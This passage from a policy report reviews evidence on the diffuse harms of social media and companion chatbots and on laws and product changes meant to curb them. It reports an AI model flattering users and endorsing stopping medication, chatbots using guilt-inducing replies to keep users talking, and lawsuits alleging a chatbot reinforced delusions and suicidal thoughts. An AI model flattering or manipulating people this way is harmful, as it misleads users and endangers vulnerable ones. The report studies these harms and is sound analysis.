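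Facebook also spread in stages. It began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one group of American colleges after another until September 2006, when the general public could join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health. They took the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook and subtracted the change over the same period at colleges that hadn't. This removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of events that affected every student, but not the effects of anything else that arrived at each college along with Facebook.

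Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to an increase in depression from 25 to about 27 students in every 100. The effect grew with the length of exposure to Facebook and was larger among students living off campus, who were more likely to miss the parties they now saw in photographs. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues therefore think the main cause was unflattering comparison with other people's lives. Their evidence relies on students' own reports. Facebook was also much simpler then, with no news feed for most of the study period, so the estimate may not apply to today's apps.

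Both studies depended on a product reaching some places years before others. ChatGPT became available across most of the world within months of its release in November 2022, so researchers have far fewer places to compare.

### Paying people to leave

The largest trial of leaving social media took place before the 2020 American presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, and the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned.

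On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who left Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological interventions designed to improve wellbeing average about 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram effect didn't meet the researchers' standard for significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. In exploratory analyses, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

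Phone records help explain why the benefit was so small. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of theirs that way. The trial therefore mainly compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps, and hardly at all with time spent with friends.

Meta, which owns both platforms, co-ran the trial, but the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text. Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check the usual shortcut of comparing heavy users with light ones, and found that it gave wrong answers, with errors in unpredictable directions. That is a strong reason to distrust similar comparisons of chatbot users.

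In the same experiment, leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of the news and may also have reduced their belief in false stories. Their hostility towards the other party barely changed. A platform can both inform and mislead the same person, so keeping people away from it is a crude remedy for epistemic degradation.

### When people use what they would rather nobody had

When one person quits Instagram, their friends still make weekend plans on it. To test how much this matters, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that some of them would later get a real offer of a randomly chosen sum if their answers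 suggested they would accept it. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

The researchers then described a different deal, in which all participating students at the university would deactivate together. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. Most students who didn't use the apps would also pay. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

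Together, the two answers give a rough estimate of how much being left out costs a student. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok while everybody else uses it is worth −$24. Being the only one who doesn't use it is worth $55 less than that, or −$79, so the student does better by staying on TikTok. For Instagram, staying is worth −$6 and being left out is worth −$53.

These are averages, and many students liked the apps. The evidence on TikTok is also inconsistent, because 60% of its users attached a negative value to its existence on their campus but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The researchers promised to carry out the joint deactivation only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In a 2023 draft, students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, so some may have treated the question as hypothetical. Some of the researchers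 have founded a company that organises shared breaks from social media. But when the researchers asked about map apps as a check, only 5% of people wanted a world without them, so the answers don't simply reflect a general dislike of technology.

If the trap is real, telling people to use more self-control won't free them, because anyone who quits alone is left out. A rule that covers a whole school or age group makes quitting less isolating for everyone at once. It also answers part of the paternalism objection, since it can give people something they want but can't get by themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues are more cautious about adults. They doubt that a broad ban would make sense and would rather restrict features that make it unpleasant not to have an account, such as showing comments only to account holders.

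A collective rule can also increase displacement. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, a 2025 paper by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, compared a TikTok ban for everyone with one person leaving it alone. People valued other social apps much more when everyone was leaving TikTok, presumably because their friends would need an alternative too.

The trap is probably weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends have never tried one. It could still arise through competition. A student who wants to write her own essays may feel she has to use AI if the rest of the class hands in work polished by it, since one student avoiding AI wouldn't change how the teacher marks. Researchers could test this by asking students what they would pay for a term in which nobody in the class used AI.

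### Changing what the feed shows

Most social media platforms rank posts by predicting what each user will respond to. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) instead showed a random group of users the newest posts first around the 2020 election. More than 40,000 people on Facebook and Instagram took part for three months. Users who saw the newest posts first spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their views on issues and their feelings about the other party didn't measurably change.

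Two companion experiments on Facebook gave similar results. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced how much political news people saw and how much they knew about the news, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from just over half to about 36%, which did not significantly change any of eight measures of attitudes.

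The simplest reading is that ranking matters less to political opinion than critics think, at least over three months in adults who have already made up their minds. But even a trial this large could miss a harm that matters to a society. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, and in the earlier arithmetic, a uniform shift of 0.1 was enough to push about 6 million more people per billion over a threshold. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that, during the trial, Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with an ordinary feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

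Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents up or down the feeds of about 1,200 people. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers moved only posts they had reason to think harmful, whereas sorting a feed by date removes some harmful posts but brings in others.

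For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been reading posts in chronological order made some of their opinions more conservative. Switching it off for people who already had it did not make their opinions less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. This could explain why the Meta trials found so little, since they mostly removed an exposure people had had for years. Similarly, stopping a chatbot from flattering its users may not undo the beliefs and habits they acquired while it was flattering them, which strengthens the case for testing defaults before release.

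### Duties to remove posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. Platforms with more than 2 million German users had to remove plainly illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. A company that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million.

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German tweets on subjects such as migration with Austrian ones, which the German law didn't cover, and found that the German tweets became less hateful. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) measured offline effects by comparing places where many people followed the far right on social media with places where few did. The law reduced attacks on refugees by about 1% for each standard deviation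 increase in this far-right social media use. The effect is small, and the estimate assumes that attacks in both kinds of place would otherwise have followed the same trend, but it is rare evidence that a rule about online posts changed offline behavior.

Critics expected companies to delete lawful posts to be safe. Early figures from Facebook don't show mass deletion under the act. In the first half of 2018, Facebook received complaints about 1,704 posts and removed 362. But it had made its complaint form hard to find, and the authorities later fined it €2 million for this. It also removed far more posts under its own worldwide rules. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined deleted comments from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden and judged that at least 87.5% had been legal. It couldn't tell how many had been removed because of a law, a company's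 own rules or the preferences of whoever ran the page. The critics may be right, but neither set of figures is enough to tell.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose in areas such as elections, public debate and users' wellbeing, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. A duty to assess and reduce risks suits a diffuse harm better than a duty to remove posts, because a company must consider the effect of its whole design even if every post is lawful.

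Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, two years after it began investigating X. It fined the company €120 million for a misleading "verified" badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law because they encouraged compulsive use. The company can then reply or offer changes. The TikTok case is more relevant to chatbots than the X fine because it concerns features that affect every user slightly. The Commission could help researchers measure the effects of any new design by requiring companies to release it to some users before others.

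### Limits on time and age

From 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) found that the rule added only about a minute and a half to teenagers' sleep each night. Children could log in with a parent's identity number, and phone games were largely exempt.

China went further in November 2019 and limited under-18s to 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined more than 7 billion hours of play recorded before and after the rule. They found no fall in heavy play, meaning more than four hours a day on six days of the week. The records didn't include players' ages, so a change among adults could have hidden a fall among minors. If minors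 were a tenth of the heavy players and half of them stopped, for example, the total would fall by only 5%. The data also came from games built with one company's software and ended before China tightened the limit to about three hours a week in 2021. The study is good evidence against a large drop in heavy play across those games, but weaker evidence about children.

Australia's age limit is the closest test of a collective rule on social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children around the start of the rule and about 1,000 of them again three months later, with advice from Stanford University. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results.

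| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses Pinterest, which the regulator did not list as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
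| Parent didn't know that the child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, finds that about a fifth of the children with accounts had lost them, on balance, but most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. Children also used messaging apps and online games more often. They don't seem to have replaced social media with chatbots, since their chatbot use showed no statistically significant change.

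The rule failed mostly because platforms did not check ages properly. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Far fewer had needed software to disguise their location. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarises an independent study in the *British Medical Journal* with similar findings. The study followed 408 adolescents, and after three months more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19% had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. The rule may therefore have reduced use slightly more than the fall alone suggests, but the age groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

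The government defends the rule by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a drinking age can help even though some teenagers still get beer. But a drinking age depends on shops asking for identification, and many of the platforms haven't asked so far, so the first months tested weak enforcement more than an age limit.

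Enforcement may improve. A bill from June would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). In October the government said it would sue the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The News International, 2026, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*).

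The most encouraging figures are on what children think other children do. If children stay on social media because others do, the pressure to use it should ease as more of them leave, and both children and parents reported slightly less pressure. That could make it easier for more children to leave. But the decline could also stop there, because a child whose friends nearly all still use Snapchat gains nothing from a rule that removes only her. The change in parents' awareness is worrying, since a child who uses a platform in secret is less likely to tell an adult when something goes wrong. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate any of these changes from the effects of a new school year or of children growing a few months older.

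### Helping people judge for themselves

People object less to measures that help the user without changing the product. An accuracy prompt asks someone to judge whether a headline is true before they decide what to share, on the theory that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about truth. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that prompts reduced the intention to share false headlines by about 10%. When other researchers repeated one early experiment, they found no effect with 701 people and a small effect after adding 882 more. Researchers have mostly measured the effect within one survey or over about a day, and people may learn to ignore a prompt they see every day.

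Another approach, called prebunking, teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they encounter it. For example, a 90-second video might explain how a false choice between two options works. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues showed such videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked about 22,000 people one test question within a day (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often. Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed more than 11,000 people across five experiments and found that the benefit of texts and videos could last a month, that the benefit of games faded faster, and that reminders helped.

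People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without coming to hold truer beliefs. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed tests of prebunking games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of everything, including true stories. That would be a poor result for a society that needs people to know whom to trust.

Volunteers on X write community notes to correct particular claims in misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, and most proposed notes never appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) compared posts that got a note with similar posts that didn't. Posts collected about 46% fewer reposts than expected after a note appeared, but only about 12% fewer over their whole life, because most of the sharing had happened before the note arrived.

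None of these aids transfers easily to chatbots. Community notes depend on thousands of people seeing the same post, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private, so nobody else sees its errors. A provider could build in accuracy prompts, for example by having the chatbot suggest a source to check before an important decision, but people who have come to trust the chatbot may ignore the suggestion. These aids are worth having because they are cheap and do little harm, but their effects are too small and short-lived to make up for a product that misleads people every day.

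### Limits set by speech law

A government can put a drug on a list and ban its sale without showing that any particular dose would hurt anyone, but it can't ban opinions, rumours or annoying videos this way, because most of what people say is lawful even when it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The justices worried about giving the state a general power to punish falsehood.

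American courts also require proof that is rarely available for diffuse harms. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court required a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, but the state had mainly correlations, and its own expert had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Under that standard, the Italian study could hardly justify a law against soap operas, even though its design was much better than that of any evidence California offered. As a harm is spread over more people, its effect on each person shrinks, and restricting what they may see becomes harder to justify.

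A platform's choice of which posts to show can itself count as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court compared a platform that applies its own standards to its feed with a newspaper editor, though it left open how it would treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. European law gives governments more room, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, but that room is limited. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a law similar to Germany's NetzDG, reasoning that companies facing a 24-hour deadline and a large fine would remove lawful posts as well.

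Courts are more likely to uphold rules that concern something other than the message. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, because Congress had acted over foreign control of users' data. Later that year it upheld age checks for pornographic websites because states may keep sexual material from children. That reasoning wouldn't cover a feed of make-up videos or a chatbot that helps with homework. Rules that limit autoplay or night-time notifications, give researchers access to data, or require audits of companies' risk assessments also avoid a ruling on what is true. Even these rules can be attacked as censorship. Vice-President JD Vance described the coming fine on X as a punishment for refusing to censor, though none of the three breaches concerned what users could post.

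## Laws and product changes aimed at chatbot harms

New York's law on companion chatbots, the first in the United States, took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature. Most of the new rules have not yet taken effect. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws specifically on companion chatbots. Only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force, and the other nine start in 2027.

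No published research yet shows what any of these laws has done for users. JCOTS finds little evidence that particular features cause emotional harm across a population, and it refers to "untested policy solutions". It still recommends legislation, because companies' voluntary promises did little about social media and a lack of public data delayed action for years. Until there are results, the best guide is evidence about the link between chatbot use and harm that each measure acts on. A measure can change what users know, how the chatbot behaves, who may use it, what harm costs the company, or the schools and workplaces around the user.

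### Notices and reminders

All twelve state laws require providers to disclose that the chatbot is a machine. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours. Some states require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. California requires the general notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). California also requires companies to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. The European Union's AI Act has required a similar notice since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine.

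The New York legislator Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human, and that an interruption may stop an attachment from forming.

Trials of labels give that idea little support. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by AI. They told some people that an AI had written it, others that a human had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone given a label believed it. The message moved opinion by about 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

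Labeling a chatbot as a machine can have a large effect when people don't already know that it is one. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) used a chatbot to call more than 6,200 customers of a financial company with an offer, and purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine. Without that disclosure, the customers would have assumed that a person was calling. A similar label on ChatGPT would tell users nothing new, because they already know that they are using a chatbot.

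Labels can also do harm. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true and written by a person. In a 2026 article, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could distress isolated users, some of whom confide in it for that very reason. They draw on earlier research and did not test the reminders, so their argument is a reason to run a trial before making reminders more frequent.

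The closest evidence on break reminders comes from gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a pop-up that an online casino showed after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. About 4,200 sessions reached that point before the casino introduced the pop-up, and about as many did afterwards. Five of the earlier sessions ended there, compared with 45 of the later ones. That is a ninefold increase, but about 99% of sessions still continued after the pop-up.

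A reminder every three hours also misses nearly everybody. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The reminder therefore reaches only a small group of very heavy users and does nothing about an attachment that builds up over ten minutes every evening.

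### Rules on behaviour

The twelve laws also require providers to look for signs of suicidal intent and refer the user to help. New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires "reasonable efforts". This is the only part of the problem where a single message can reveal the danger, much as a DNA order can. But a referral may not be enough. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, more than 100 times to seek help. From July 2027, SB 243 will make companies report how many referrals they issue each year. A high number could mean good detection or many users in distress, but it wouldn't show that anyone got help.

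California's second law regulates chatbot design much more than its first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces it. From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default. It must also limit a child's use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can loosen these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". It must also assess the risks before each major release and submit to independent audits, and the attorney general will report on these audits from 2028.

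The evidence behind these provisions is uneven. The ban on discouraging children from taking breaks has the strongest support. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) tested manipulative replies to goodbyes, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, in experiments with 3,300 adults. These replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after they had tried to leave, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The rule is easy to check, since an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot repeatedly and count the manipulative replies. Trials on adults support the flattery rule, but there is no agreed measure of what counts as disproportionate. The British warmth trial suggests that the memory rule may achieve little, though the trial lasted only a month.

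The two California laws seem to leave children with fewer legal protections for six months. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals SB 243's protections for known minors, including the break reminder. According to the law's text, the repeal takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacements don't take effect until July. Companies could keep the old safeguards voluntarily in the meantime.

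New York's second law starts on 1 January 2027 and outlaws a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s, including flattery, claims to be a real person and encouragement to keep secrets. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law covers almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive answers, but exempts narrow tools such as customer service bots. A violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, says that several categories are vague or undefined. For example, a chatbot that tells a boy his poem is lovely might or might not be breaking the law. Because of this uncertainty, companies may make chatbots colder than the legislators intended, though the British trial suggests that this would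 at least not increase attachment.

China's rules target dependence directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator issued draft rules that barred providers of human-like AI services from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. The draft also required providers to monitor users for dependence and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Monitoring for dependence means analysing people's most private conversations, which is a serious intrusion in any country and a worse one where the state can demand the results.

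Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort someone's behaviour in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm, as well as those that exploit vulnerabilities such as age. Its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, which makes it one of the few laws written with something like diffuse harm in mind. But a regulator has to show that the harm is significant, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on satisfaction with one's friends probably wouldn't qualify. The Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments, delayed other parts of the act but left this ban and the chatbot notice alone.

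### Age checks that change adults' chatbots

Most of the twelve state laws protect minors only once a provider knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Under the newer laws, companies no longer benefit from not asking. In California a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that phone operating systems will pass an age bracket to apps, but companies will need another method for web browser users. Under the state's proposed regulations, ticking a box that says "I am 18" would not be enough. New York's ban on unsafe features also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer a way to prove age without government identification and then delete the age data.

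An adult in New York who doesn't want to prove their age will therefore get the less flattering chatbot. That comes close to a protective default that adults can change, though the legislators had children in mind. It also gives adults a reason to resent the law. The first months of Australia's social media rule showed that such laws depend heavily on companies checking ages properly.

Connecticut's test is stricter than the others. Tobey and colleagues report that a company there may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it can foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Determined users can get almost any general model to produce something harmful, so a strict reading would in effect ban companion chatbots for minors. If the test were read more loosely, a court would have to decide how much capability for harm the law allows.

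### What providers change by themselves

About 100 million people live in the twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI can change the chatbot's responses to all of them within a day.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, accidentally made it praise absurd business plans and applaud people for stopping their medication. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because people in a trial release liked it and the company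 had no specific test for flattery before launch.

This is the strongest case for treating providers as a point of control. Within a few days, one company found a flaw and removed it for every user, which no regulator could have done. It is also a warning, because the same company had just released the flaw to those users. The flattery was so obvious that users posted jokes about it. A model only slightly more flattering than the last one might have stayed in use.

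OpenAI has since reported large improvements. It said GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering replies to 6% or less of a set of test prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. That October it estimated that another update had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. Clinicians who reviewed a set of difficult conversations found that the updated model gave 42% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI ran these tests itself, against its own standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of ratings. The tests also measure only the replies, and OpenAI hasn't shown that users who got the better ones saw more of their friends.

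When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users who felt they had lost a friend protested, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. It soon made GPT-5 warmer as well. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose it by then, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would still be 800,000 people. Many of them were presumably among the users most attached to the model.

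OpenAI faces commercial pressure to keep people using ChatGPT. According to the *New York Times*'s *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But it began to show advertisements in early 2026, and each extra conversation can bring in more advertising revenue, whereas under a flat monthly fee it only adds computing costs. SB 1119 limits this incentive only slightly. It stops companies from using a child's personal information to target advertising in chats, but still allows advertisements based on interests the child expresses during a session.

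Open-weight models limit what any provider's default can achieve. The state laws bind an operator that makes a chatbot available, but a person who runs a downloaded model at home has no operator. Training an open-weight model to be reserved would not solve the problem either, because anyone with the parameters can make it warmer, as the British researchers did with Llama 3.1.

Some people use these models for companionship. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, examined 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that role-play made up about half of the text handled by open-weight models. Much of this is games and fiction, and OpenRouter's customers are hardly typical, but it suggests that a strict rule for large providers would push some attached users towards services with fewer safeguards. A small company that builds an app on an open-weight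 model is still an operator under the law, but if it is abroad and has no assets in California, the attorney general may be able to do little. This matters little for most people, since they use whatever ChatGPT or Gemini gives them.

### The proposal to recall companion chatbots

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, thinks rules on single features are too piecemeal. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) describes three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design, and the loss of social skills. Most laws deal with the first. Bernstein would require companies to prove that a companion chatbot is safe before selling it, as drug makers must. Because so many are already on the market, Bernstein sees an urgent need for recalls, which would remove a chatbot from the market until its maker fixes it.

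Bernstein points out that most recalls of cars and medicines are voluntary because companies know that a regulator could order one. A company that makes its chatbot less engaging on its own loses users to rivals, so the proposed recall power would also help by setting a minimum standard for every company. OpenAI's memo about daily users is good evidence of this competitive pressure. Bernstein considers proposals to bar minors from companion chatbots, such as the GUARD Act in Congress, to be effectively recalls, since companies could bring the products back once they were safe.

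That holds only if somebody defines "safe". Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a chatbot caused fewer than one severe crisis per 10,000 users a year. By a standard statistical rule, the maker would have to follow about 30,000 users for a year and see no cases. Some people would have crises without the chatbot, so a real study would need a comparison group and far more participants. A large provider could run such a study, but it replaces its models every few months and would have to start again each time. Without a standard that providers can meet, a recall would in effect be a ban.

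The evidence of harm is also weaker than Bernstein suggests. The proposal cites research by OpenAI and MIT to claim that heavy use increases loneliness, but that trial can't show whether heavy use led to loneliness or the reverse. The proposal also cites a fall in the time young Americans spend with friends, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but the US Surgeon General had already put the figure at 40 minutes in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The randomised Replika trial found no detectable effect on loneliness. The fear that children won't learn to handle disagreement is plausible, but trials on adults can't test it.

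Users could also lose something that helps them. Bernstein mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have recovered anyway, but it would be reckless to assume that Replika helped none of them. When Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described grief at the loss of a partner, and moderators of their online forum posted suicide-prevention contacts.

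These objections are strongest against a sudden recall from adults who already depend on a product, and weaker against stopping new accounts for children, which is closer to what Bernstein has in mind. Character.AI, a leading companion service, did something similar in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s after gradually reducing their time limits over a few weeks.

### Lawsuits and the single injury

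Character.AI made that change while families were suing it over the deaths of children. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle two of the cases on sealed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). Those two cases therefore produced no verdict for later courts to follow.

The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve of them, including Raine's, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). They argue in part for strict product liability, under which they need not prove carelessness if the product was less safe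 than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI replies that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. Plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October. In November the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

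These cases have a named victim and a transcript. A diffuse harm usually has neither, which makes it hard to prove in court that a chatbot caused a particular person's illness. Suppose that 4% of people become seriously depressed in a year, that 6% of otherwise similar heavy chatbot users do, and that the chatbot causes the difference. Among 100,000 heavy users, 6,000 would become depressed, 2,000 of them because of the chatbot. Each of the 6,000 would therefore have a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it, but a civil court normally requires a probability of more than one in two. On the statistics alone, all 6,000 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 2,000 illnesses its chatbot caused. If the chatbot more than doubled the risk, everyone who became depressed could win, including those who would have fallen ill anyway.

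States can avoid this problem because consumer protection law lets them seek penalties without tracing each injury. Eight states sued OpenAI under such law on 14 October 2026. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust and then abused that trust. Their model is New Mexico's case against Meta, which has produced $942 million in penalties and other relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026). Besides money, the eight states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works.

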